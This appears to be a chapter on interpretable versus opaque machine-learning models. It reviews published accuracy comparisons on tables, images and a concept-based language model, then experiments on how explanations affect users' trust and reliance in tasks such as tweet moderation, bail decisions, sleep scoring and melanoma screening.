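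Wolf and colleagues argue that if a method could summarise an opaque model's decisions without error, we could use the resulting readable model instead. So either the opaque model is unnecessary or its explanations are sometimes wrong, in which case a person who is refused bail can't tell whether the explanation they were given is correct.

Rudin's other premise is that, for tables of data with meaningful columns, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as the best opaque one. Part of her reasoning is that when many different models predict about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her leading example, predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. If a readable model is as accurate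 as an opaque one, the opaque model has no advantage in accuracy to make up for its unreliable explanations.

An explanation of a single case can be free of error without being able to replace the model. For example, "Deleting 'late' lowers this letter's Returns score by 0.5" may be exactly true of an opaque sorter, but nobody could use it to sort the next letter. The premise about explanations is therefore weaker than it seems, though it is stronger against summaries of a whole model.

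Defenders of opaque models also point to the consequences of errors. A screening program that is right about one more patient in every hundred gives 1,000 more correct results among 100,000 patients. Zhang and colleagues describe the belief behind this position, which is that an opaque model is sometimes acceptable if explanation tools let people understand how it reached its decisions. They contrast it with the belief that transparent models have value even though opaque ones may sometimes be more accurate. Supporters of this second belief are prepared to give up some accuracy. Rudin goes further and argues that choosing a transparent model often doesn't require giving up any.

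Selbæk and Hammer point out that, when features are independent, explaining an opaque model with one curve per feature loses the same information as fitting an additive model to the data. In either case, the reader learns nothing about interactions. Unlike the additive model, though, the opaque model can still use interactions to predict. An organisation that keeps the opaque model may therefore get better predictions, but the explanation will leave out the interactions that improved them.

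How much this matters depends on the size of the accuracy gap, which varies a great deal from one kind of data to another.

### Additive models and boosted trees

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an early comparison on problems with several classes. Their additive model was an explainable boosting machine with one curve for each feature and class, and no terms for pairs of features. The opaque model was an ensemble of boosted trees. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

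| Dataset | Classes | Features | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 11 | 48 | 0.832 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Shuttle | 7 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 39 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.447 |
| Infant mortality | 12 | 85 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.246 |
| Covertype | 7 | 12 | 0.356 | 0.538 | 0.938 |

On four of the five datasets the additive model came within three percentage points of the trees. On Sensorless both models were nearly perfect, although the additive model made about three times as many errors (0.3% against 0.1%). On Diabetes both were poor. Guessing among three classes would score 0.333, and the trees beat that by 0.114 and the additive model by 0.095. Because neither model learned much from those features, the small gap on Diabetes is weak evidence that readable models lose no accuracy when there is more to learn.

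The gap on Shuttle may be due to chance, since the additive model's score had a standard deviation of 0.031 over five random splits of the data. The additive model did slightly better than the trees on Shuttle when measured by the loss function used in training, evaluated on new cases.

The exception is Covertype, where the additive model did much worse than the trees. The task is to use 12 features, such as elevation and soil, to predict which of seven types of forest grows on a piece of land. The average loss was 0.608 for the additive model and 0.087 for the trees. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct class of 54% and 92%, respectively.

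### What a missing interaction can cost

A small imaginary forest shows how a gap of that size can arise. Suppose that land comes in four equally common kinds, with one type of tree on each:

| | Shaded slope | Sunny slope |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spruce | Pine |
| High | Pine | Spruce |

An additive model computes the margin of spruce over pine as b + f(elevation) + g(slope). The margin must be positive for the two kinds of land with spruce, so the sum of those two margins must be positive too:

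2b + f(low) + g(shaded) + f(high) + g(sunny) > 0

For the two kinds with pine, the sum must be negative:

2b + f(low) + g(sunny) + f(high) + g(shaded) < 0

The two sums contain the same terms, so they can't have opposite signs. Whatever curves the model learns, it will get at least one kind of land wrong. In practice both curves stay flat and every prediction is 50%, because half of the low land has spruce and half has pine, and the same is true of high, shaded and sunny land. A decision tree that splits on elevation and then on slope is always right.

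A post-hoc explanation that plots one curve per feature would show flat curves for that tree, as it did for x1 times x2, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters.

An additive model with a term for the pair of features would predict this forest perfectly, so an opaque model isn't required. The explanation would be a table of four numbers. Interactions are a problem for readable models when there are many of them or when they involve several features.

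The gap on Covertype probably comes from interactions. Zhang and colleagues also tested additive models made of smooth curves, fitted with quite different software, and these scored 0.507, close to the 0.538 of their own model. The similar scores from two ways of fitting an additive model suggest that the additive form itself causes the gap. Zhang and colleagues tuned the trees' settings but left their own model on its defaults, though tuning alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference. Adding pair terms and measuring how much the gap shrinks would be a more direct test.

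### Newer comparisons on tables

Two comparisons from 2026 found small differences. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer and colleagues used seven datasets, on subjects such as credit risk, blood donation and software defects, to test networks that generate new weights for each input. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

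| Model | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.829 |
| Random forest | 0.828 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 |
| Input-dependent weights with local fidelity regularization | 0.818 |
| Input-dependent weights, original version | 0.808 |
| TabResNet (opaque neural network) | 0.787 |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 0.662 |

The penalty that made the explanations more faithful also raised the average by 0.010, but the penalised network did worse than the original on two datasets. On one of them, which has 1,636 features, the tuning procedure set too strong a penalty.

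Plain logistic regression came within 0.009 of the best model and scored highest on blood donation. This supports Rudin's premise about accuracy, at least for data like these. The networks with changing weights, whose explanations are harder to trust, scored no higher on average than this model with one fixed weight per feature.

The formula-learning classifier in *ECSEL* gives similar support. *ECSEL* compares it with logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and a neural network on 11 datasets of 150 to nearly 400,000 cases. The classifier came within one percentage point of the best model on nine of them. Tree ensembles did better on the other two, where one class was extremely rare. On the COMPAS data, which come from the same setting as Rudin's example, ECSEL was right 68.5% of the time, boosted trees 68.2% and a random forest 67.7%.

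The evidence for ECSEL's most striking win is limited. On a dataset of liver patients, its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 72.4% for boosted trees, and it found 42% of the smaller class, compared with 6% for the trees. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 116 people, 33 of them in the smaller class, which would make the difference in accuracy four people. The trees' 6% also depends on the cut-off for assigning a case to the smaller class. With a lower cut-off, they would have found more of that class but raised more false alarms.

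Neither comparison included an explainable boosting machine or a tabular foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on many tables. Hammer and colleagues also left out the largest datasets in their collection because tuning every model on them would have taken too much computing. Flexible models have the most chance to learn complicated interactions on large datasets, as Covertype's 581,012 cases suggest.

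### Photographs

For images, the fairest comparison is between networks of the same design with and without the constraint that makes them interpretable. Wolf and colleagues made this comparison for SIC, their classifier that compares a new picture with reference photographs. They built SIC on three network designs, with roughly 8, 26 and 81 million parameters, and compared each version with an opaque classifier of the same design.

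| Task | SIC compared with the opaque version |
|---|---|
| Objects in everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | At least 0.29 points better |
| Cloudy areas in chest X-rays (RSNA) | At most 0.65 points worse |
| 120 breeds of dog (Stanford Dogs) | 3.7 points worse |

The loss in accuracy occurred on the task with the most similar classes. This may be because a few reference photographs per breed don't capture the small differences between breeds, but one dataset isn't enough to establish a pattern.

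The older readable designs were less accurate overall than the other methods in the comparison. These were ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a picture, and BagNet, which classifies small patches separately. On the computer-generated birds of FunnyBirds, though, BagNet was about one point more accurate than SIC, perhaps because those birds can be recognised from their separate parts, however the parts are arranged. The study did not include a concept bottleneck model, which would have needed concept labels for the training photographs.

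Rudin's premise about accuracy therefore has some support beyond tabular data, but it depends on the model's design. SIC showed almost no difference in accuracy from the opaque model on the chest X-rays, whereas ProtoPNet's results alone would have suggested that interpretable image classifiers are inaccurate.

### A language model built from concepts

Text is a harder case because language models learn from huge amounts of data and use complicated combinations of words. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs aimed to show that even here an interpretable model gives up little. Their model, Steerling-8B, computes each word's score as a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. The layer that does this holds 4% of the model's parameters, and they calculate that it would hold less than 1% in the largest models.

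They measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training four families of smaller models. Two families predicted the next word in the usual way, one with the concept layer and one without. The other two filled in hidden words, as Steerling-8B does, again with and without the layer. For each computing budget, they trained models of several sizes to find the best one. The largest budget was about a thousand times the smallest.

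Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer introduced a "small, fixed scaling offset" instead of a penalty that grew with the budget. If the layer raised the average loss by 0.02 at the smallest budget, for instance, a fixed offset would leave the difference at 0.02 at the largest budget, while a growing penalty might raise it to 0.10. On the measures they chose, larger models were also easier to interpret. For example, the larger models identified concepts more accurately and left less of each prediction to the remainder.

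The offset that Madsen and colleagues report may not be a fixed loss of accuracy. They describe it as a shift in the compute-optimal scaling exponents. In studies of this kind, these exponents usually describe how fast the best model size and the amount of training text should grow with the available computing, so a constant shift in them does not directly measure lost accuracy. If an exponent for the loss itself shifted by a constant, the gap would slowly widen. The effect would still be small, since with a shift of 0.001, a thousandfold increase in computing would multiply the ratio of the two losses by 1.007.

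Guide Labs then trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared it with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of theirs, which would be a gap of up to about 6 points if they averaged 60.

The benchmark comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Steerling-8B's smaller amount of training may explain part of the shortfall, in which case the concept layer lowers the score by less than 10%. But the models also differ in their training text and in how they generate words, and if Steerling-8B had better text, the concept layer could be lowering the score by more than 10%. Measuring the effect directly at this size would require training a version of Steerling-8B without the concept layer on the same text. The families of smaller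 models are closer to that test, so they are better evidence than the benchmark average.

All of these figures come from the company that sells the approach. If they are correct, developers can build a language model from named concepts with a modest loss of accuracy.

### What makes a comparison fair

The way researchers set up a comparison, most obviously how they tune the models, can make a readable model look better or worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues tuned only the trees, which put their own model at a disadvantage. Hammer and colleagues gave every model 50 attempts to find good settings, and the ECSEL paper gave every model 30. Equal numbers of attempts can still be unfair to a model with many sensitive settings, which may need more. In Hammer and colleagues' comparison, TabNet scored 0.434 on credit card approvals, worse than guessing, while logistic regression scored 0.915 on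 the same data. This suggests that something went wrong in TabNet's training, so beating it there is weak evidence that a readable model is accurate.

The models should also receive the same features. In the ECSEL case study on predicting which visitors to an online shop would buy something, the most important feature was the value of the pages viewed divided by the rate at which visitors left them. This ratio turns an interaction between two columns into a single column, which even a linear model can use. All of the models received it. If only the readable model had, the comparison would have measured the skill of the person who thought of the ratio.

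Such features can close much of the accuracy gap on tabular data, but they make the explanation harder to read. ECSEL's formula for the shop contains the ratio, the page value and the exit rate as three factors. A manager who looks only at the exponent of page value, 0.47, will underestimate its effect, because a higher page value also raises the ratio.

For neural networks, "the same backbone" means the same basic network with and without the readable part. Wolf and colleagues met this condition, as did Madsen and colleagues in their families of smaller models. Comparing a new readable network with an older or smaller opaque one would mix the effect of the constraint with years of unrelated progress.

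A fair comparison also has to consider how much a person must read to understand the model. Zhang and colleagues' model for infant mortality has 85 features and 12 classes, so describing it fully takes 1,020 curves. Pair terms would add more, since 85 features form 3,570 pairs. ECSEL's formula for detecting fraudulent payments has only two terms, but they contain 13 exponents in total. Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts. An explanation of one prediction is much shorter, and many of the contributions in it may be close to zero. Still, the accuracy of a model with 1,020 curves is not evidence about the accuracy of a model small enough for a doctor to check in an afternoon.

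The most informative comparison would show the accuracy of models with 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 terms next to that of the opaque model, so that readers could see how much accuracy each simplification loses. A single comparison between "interpretable" and "opaque" leaves out this tradeoff, and it lets the designer claim both the accuracy of the long version and the readability of the short one.

### When the most accurate network has the worst heatmap

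Organisations often choose the most accurate classifier first and then attach a standard explanation method to it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested how this affects the faithfulness of the explanations. They used maps of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips, with each chip marked as working or defective. The task was to sort about 173,000 maps into eight defect patterns and a class for wafers without a pattern.

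They trained four kinds of neural network and explained each with a method suited to its design. They used Grad-CAM for three. The fourth, ViT-Tiny, divides an image into small squares and uses attention weights to pass information between them. They made its heatmaps with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.

The accuracy measure was macro-F1, which is high when a classifier finds the members of each class with few false positives, and which counts every class equally. The faithfulness measure was a deletion test, which sets pixels to zero in the heatmap's order and averages the predicted class's probability. A lower average is better.

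| Network | Heatmap | Macro-F1 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 |
| ResNet18 with attention | Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of the two most accurate networks were no better than a random order of pixels, which scored about 0.50 for both. ResNet18's heatmaps highlighted nearly the same corner of every wafer, although both networks' heatmaps looked smooth and convincing.

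A weak classifier might score well on this test because its probabilities are low or it relies on a few obvious pixels. Jia and colleagues checked for this using only the 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly, and the deletion scores hardly changed. Under random deletion, ViT-Tiny also scored 0.480, close to the other networks, so low probabilities did not explain its 0.211.

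The difference came mainly from the explanation method. When the researchers used Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, its score rose to 0.492, about the same as random deletion. They also tried RISE on all four networks. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the probability changes, so it treats every network as a black box.

| Network | Own heatmap, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Own heatmap, pixels blurred |
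|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| Swin-Tiny | about 0.44 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

(These scores come from one training run per network, so they differ slightly from the averages over three runs in the previous table.)

With RISE, the gap between the networks almost disappeared. DenseNet121 was more accurate than ViT-Tiny, and by this test RISE explained it better than ViT-Tiny's own heatmap explained ViT-Tiny. This supports the defenders of opaque models, who can keep the accurate classifier and look for a better explanation. However, the deletion test favors RISE, because both work by setting parts of the image to zero. RISE also needed 4,000 runs of the network per image, whereas Attention Rollout needed one.

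Blurring the pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the order again. ResNet18 then had the best score, and ViT-Tiny was nearly the worst. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the natural choice for wafer maps, where it represents the empty background, and that a blurred cluster of defects may still be recognisable. That is reasonable, but ViT-Tiny's advantage still depends partly on how the pixels are removed. An insertion test didn't reproduce the full ranking either, as ViT-Tiny was still best but Swin-Tiny came last.

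The pattern also did not hold on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts, with and without defects. ViT-Tiny was again the least accurate network, but its heatmaps also had the worst deletion score, 0.770. DenseNet121 was again the most accurate, with a deletion score of 0.671, and ResNet18 had the best deletion score, 0.413. RISE now did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that could use it, reaching 0.938 on DenseNet121. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once for this part, so small differences may be due to chance.

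ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects in the photographs but had the worst deletion score. An inspector who judged heatmaps by whether they marked the defects would have preferred the ones that, by the deletion test, were the least faithful to their network's decisions.

The study shows that a factory can't infer the quality of a heatmap from the network's accuracy, or from the same method's success on another set of images. It can't show that accurate models are harder to explain, or that readable classifiers would have done better on these wafers, because all four networks are opaque and the deletion score depends on the explanation method and the way pixels are removed as well as on the network.

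## What explanations do to users' trust

A deletion test can show that a heatmap misdescribes a network, but only experiments with people can show whether the heatmap would lead an inspector to accept the network's mistakes. The results of these experiments depend heavily on what the researchers choose to measure.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is the trust people report having in a system, usually in a questionnaire with items such as "I can rely on this system". Reliance is following the system's advice. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

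Counting how often people agree with a model is a poor measure of reliance, because they may have reached the same answer without it. Researchers therefore often ask participants to answer alone, then show them the model's prediction and let them answer again. A switch to the model's answer is a sign of reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also need the correct answers, so that they can count switches to correct and incorrect answers separately.

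Suppose the mail company's clerk checks 100 doubtful letters, and the sorter is right about 70 of them. When she accepts its answer, the letter goes where the sorter says. When she rejects a wrong answer she always picks the correct tray, and when she rejects a right answer she always picks a wrong one. Here are three imaginary results:

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Letters in the correct tray |
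|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Convincing explanation | 67 | 27 | 94 | 70 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 67 | 5 | 72 | 92 |

The convincing explanation makes her rely on the sorter much more, and probably report more trust in it, but she gets five more letters wrong. With the explanation that exposes errors, she accepts slightly fewer answers than she did with no explanation and gets 17 more letters right. So a rise in trust or reliance doesn't show that an explanation is good, and a good explanation of a poor model should lower both.

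Some researchers instead measure calibration, which is how well people's trust matches what the model can do. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked people to rate two programs that read handwritten digits. The first had 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, and the second had 95% and 90%. Well-calibrated participants should trust the second program more, because the first may have memorised its examples. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared each person's trust ratings with the model's measured performance on the cases that person saw. Both approaches are better than asking only whether trust went up, but neither shows whether people would reject a particular wrong answer.

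### Offensive tweets and random words

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied a classifier's accuracy and its explanations separately. Participants acted as a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar" with a classifier's help. These were the same tweets, so the researchers could see which labels each person changed.

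The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The last had learned from reversed labels, so it gave the opposite answer to the first. Participants saw either no explanation, four highlighted words that strongly influenced the prediction, or four words picked at random. To check the highlights, the researchers deleted all but the four words from each tweet and ran the classifiers again. At least 97% of the predictions stayed the same with the influential words, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones. Each participant saw only one of the nine combinations of classifier and explanation, and 286 people gave usable answers.

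Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust, which is the average of 19 questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No explanation raised users' stated trust in any of the classifiers. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, highlighting random words lowered trust significantly, and highlighting influential words made no difference. For the most accurate classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do and are disappointed when they see which words it used.

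Participants' behaviour was different. The next table gives the share of opportunities in which they switched from their own label to the classifier's, for the classifier with 97% accuracy only.

| Explanation | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words | 32% | 36% |
| Random words | 19% | 17% |
| None | 26% | 6% |

People who saw a faithful explanation, which showed the words that influenced the classifier, reported less trust than people who saw no explanation. Yet they switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one far more often (36% versus 6%), and from a wrong answer to its correct one only slightly more often. The result is striking, but the evidence is thin. The classifier made about one mistake per set of tweets and each condition had about 32 people, so 36% and 6% amount to roughly ten people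 and two. Papenmeier and colleagues say that the measure varied a lot and needs more testing.

They also concluded that a faithful explanation can't trick users into trusting a bad classifier, since nobody trusted the one that was nearly always wrong. That conclusion may not extend to other tasks. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they could catch the classifier's errors without the highlights, but a patient couldn't tell whether a classifier had misjudged a photograph of a mole.

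The reversed classifier also shows that questionnaire ratings can be misleading. It always gave the opposite answer to the accurate classifier, so it was exactly as predictable, but participants rated it much less predictable. Someone who noticed the pattern could have got 97% of the tweets right by reversing its answers.

### Bail decisions with race and gender left out

The random words were unfaithful, but they also looked like nonsense. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested a more dangerous kind of explanation, one that looks sensible but hides what the model does.

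The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the program to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and failures to appear. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The classifier was right 83% of the time.

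They also produced three sets of simple rules that imitated the classifier's answers and presented these as explanations. All three matched the classifier's answers on 97% to 99% of new cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
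|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each percentage comes from about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be chance, and the students' written reasons also centred on race and gender.

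The misleading rules could match the classifier so closely because other facts about a defendant are related to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it matches a model perfectly. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, like the two identical fever fields, but here someone has a motive to name the wrong one.

The students judged the rules they were shown sensibly, and those who saw the real rules rejected the model. Nothing in the misleading explanations could have warned the others. The instructions said that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but that evidently wasn't enough to make people suspect that a model that seemed to ignore race was using it.

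### Seeing the weights of a model

Law students who saw the real classifier were right to distrust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people who can see inside a model are also better at catching its individual mistakes, in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in all. The task was to predict the prices of New York apartments, so the model produced a price instead of class scores.

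All participants received predictions from the same kind of simple weighted sum. Some could see the weights and others could not. The number of features also varied. The visible and hidden versions gave identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups had to come from the display.

People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers think the extra numbers may have overloaded them.

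This finding matters for the built-in explanations described earlier because the displayed weights were the ones the model used, yet seeing them didn't protect users from the model's mistakes. The finding may not carry over unchanged to classification, where a user chooses among a few options instead of adjusting a number. The experiments also compared visible weights with no weights, so they don't show whether a built-in explanation works better than a post-hoc one.

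### Sleep scorers who liked their explanations

Most tests of explanations involve no users, and very few involve professionals doing their own job. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite reviews that put the share of such studies at about 5%. In their own study, eight professional sleep scorers looked for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals.

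An opaque neural network suggested to scorers where the arousals were. In some sessions the scorers saw only these suggestions, while in others they also saw the network's confidence, the cut-off it used and a post-hoc explanation marking the parts of each signal that had counted most. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.3 without this additional information and 8.8 with it. The scorers' confidence in their own unaided work was 8.4, slightly lower than their trust in the explained network.

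All eight scorers said they fully understood the explanations and found them helpful for checking the suggestions. One said the work went much faster with explanations, but across the group, sessions with explanations took about twice as long. The median time rose from 18 to 36 minutes when the scorers had suggestions from the start, and from 38 to 66 minutes when they had already scored the recording by hand and used the network to check it.

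The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the network served as a check. They measured performance by dividing the scorers' F1 score by the F1 the network achieved alone on the same recording. F1 is high when a scorer finds most of the arousals with few false alarms.

| Use of the network | Explained? | Scorers with the network | Network alone | Ratio |
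|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check after scoring by hand | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Check after scoring by hand | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Suggestions from the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Suggestions from the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Each row comes from a different patient's recording, and the network did worse on the two recordings with explanations, so part of the rise in the ratio comes from the network's poorer performance. The scorers' own F1 rose by 0.07 with explanations in the checking sessions and fell by 0.04 in the others. Each condition had only one recording, so differences between the patients could account for either change.

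The answer also depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The table uses the same kind of labels the network learned from, with each recording marked by a single expert. By that standard, using the network as a check raised the scorers' average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. When Kraft and colleagues instead used a consensus of nine human scorers, the average was 0.57 with or without the network. Judged by the consensus, scorers using the network found more of the arousals but also accepted more false alarms, and they generally couldn't tell its correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

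One scorer trusted the network more than the others did, saying that it had marked 95% correctly. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust, because that scorer had the lowest F1 of the group when measured against the consensus. The remark is ambiguous, because the network found 96% of the consensus arousals, but only 35% of its marks were consensus arousals. Someone who notices that the network rarely misses an arousal can easily overlook how often it marks one falsely.

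When the same scorer later had suggestions without explanations, they looked only at the places the network had marked and finished in five minutes. The network happened to be strong on that recording, and the scorer's count of arousals was more accurate than anyone else's. Relying heavily on a good model can be sensible, but this scorer would have missed any arousal that the network missed.

The study gives good reason to think that professionals like explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the post-hoc explanation on trust, because the scorers received the confidence values at the same time. They rated those values just as useful (8.5, compared with 8.4 for the explanations of single events).

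### Blood cells and a reason to be unsure

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tried to explain why a network's prediction is uncertain instead of why it chose a class. Their method has the network rebuild the image from its internal summary. It highlights a region as a source of uncertainty if the rebuilt image differs from the original there and the pixels matter to the prediction. In one image of an immature blood cell, it highlighted the dented nucleus, which the network had difficulty classifying.

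Five medical experts judged nine pictures of blood cells. The network had classified three correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty, and three wrongly with low uncertainty. For each picture, the experts first saw the prediction and an uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw the highlighted regions and said whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

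Before they saw the highlights, the experts had only the score as a warning of error, and they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The highlights then tended to raise their confidence in the right predictions and lower it in the wrong ones that the network was unsure about. Both changes are desirable, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the picture a second time without highlights. Experts may also change their stated confidence without changing their diagnosis.

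The results were mixed for the pictures that the network got wrong with high certainty. In four of the 15 responses to these pictures, the experts became more confident in the wrong answer. All four explained that the highlighted regions matched what they had been unsure about themselves, and they took this agreement as a sign that the network could be trusted.

Wang and colleagues present the study as evidence that their explanations improve calibration. The results are encouraging for cases where the network reports low confidence. But users most need help when the network is confident and wrong, and the explanations did not clearly help in those cases.

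### Skin lesions and advance warnings

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a model's weaknesses beforehand prevents misplaced trust. In a preregistered online experiment, 418 people in the United Kingdom rated 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. The introduction varied, but everyone saw the same type of panel, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the network. The experiment therefore can't show what effect explanations have compared with no explanation.

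One group saw no examples in the introduction. Another saw high-confidence predictions, a third saw low-confidence predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. For each of the 15 cases, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 and estimated how accurate the prediction was. The best estimators earned a bonus.

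The kind of example made no difference to trust. Compared with no examples, the warning about altered photographs had a small effect on the case-by-case ratings, which depended on which measure of the network's performance the researchers used as the benchmark. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration on average, and the introduction for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. Some of that 31% would appear even if they had noticed nothing. For example, someone who rates every case 70 will be about 3 points off if 11 of the 15 predictions are right, and about 17 points off if only eight are. The set of cases explained 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and this figure is a better guide to how much people responded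 to what they saw.

Participants gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they trusted a prediction, whether it was trustworthy and how accurate it was, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Researchers who ask only about trust may often be getting a rough guess at accuracy.

### Averages over many experiments

Small studies with different tasks tend to disagree, so it helps to pool them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The sleep study fits that average, but the tweet study doesn't. The correlation doesn't show how much of the added trust was deserved, which would require knowing how often people followed wrong advice.

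*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system performed worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations did not significantly change this. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had reported one likely reason, that explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

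In other studies described by Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate when an explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. Less experienced clinicians gained more from explanations than experienced ones. People also relied less on wrong advice when the program made them stop and think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its recommendation. This method doesn't require a better explanation.

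### Evidence for every option

People who are asked to decide first must still accept or reject a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation. He argued that when a program gives an answer and then justifies it, people tend to either follow the answer without much thought or ignore it. His alternative, evaluative AI, lets the user consider any option and shows the evidence for and against it.

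The mail company's sorter could do this with the numbers it already has. The table below gives the contributions to each class score for the letter with "refund" and "late", after subtracting the average over the three classes.

| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.03 | +0.27 | −0.23 |
| "refund" | 0.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| "late" | −0.67 | +0.83 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.70 | +0.10 | +0.60 |

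A clerk who sees only the recommendation, "Returns, because of 'refund'", has little reason to think about Delivery. The full table shows her that "late" is good evidence for Delivery. If she reads in the letter that the customer wants the delivery charge refunded, she can discount "refund" as evidence for Returns and choose Delivery.

The totals in the last row weaken the idea, because anyone can find the largest one, which effectively makes it a recommendation. Leaving out the totals would force the clerk to weigh the words herself, but she may add them up badly. The table also grows with the number of classes, so a program with a thousand classes would have to select which ones to show, and that selection would also steer the user.

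Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI*, using weight of evidence to produce the positive and negative evidence. They compared this approach with giving a recommendation and an explanation, and with giving an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for the options made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to reject the model's prediction when it was right. The result supports Miller's idea, but these mistaken rejections would matter more with a very accurate model, because more of its predictions would be right.

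Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners. They could use the weight-of-evidence explanations, but most had trouble with the priors. A reader who overlooks the prior may conclude from a fever that a patient probably has flu, even when flu is uncommon.

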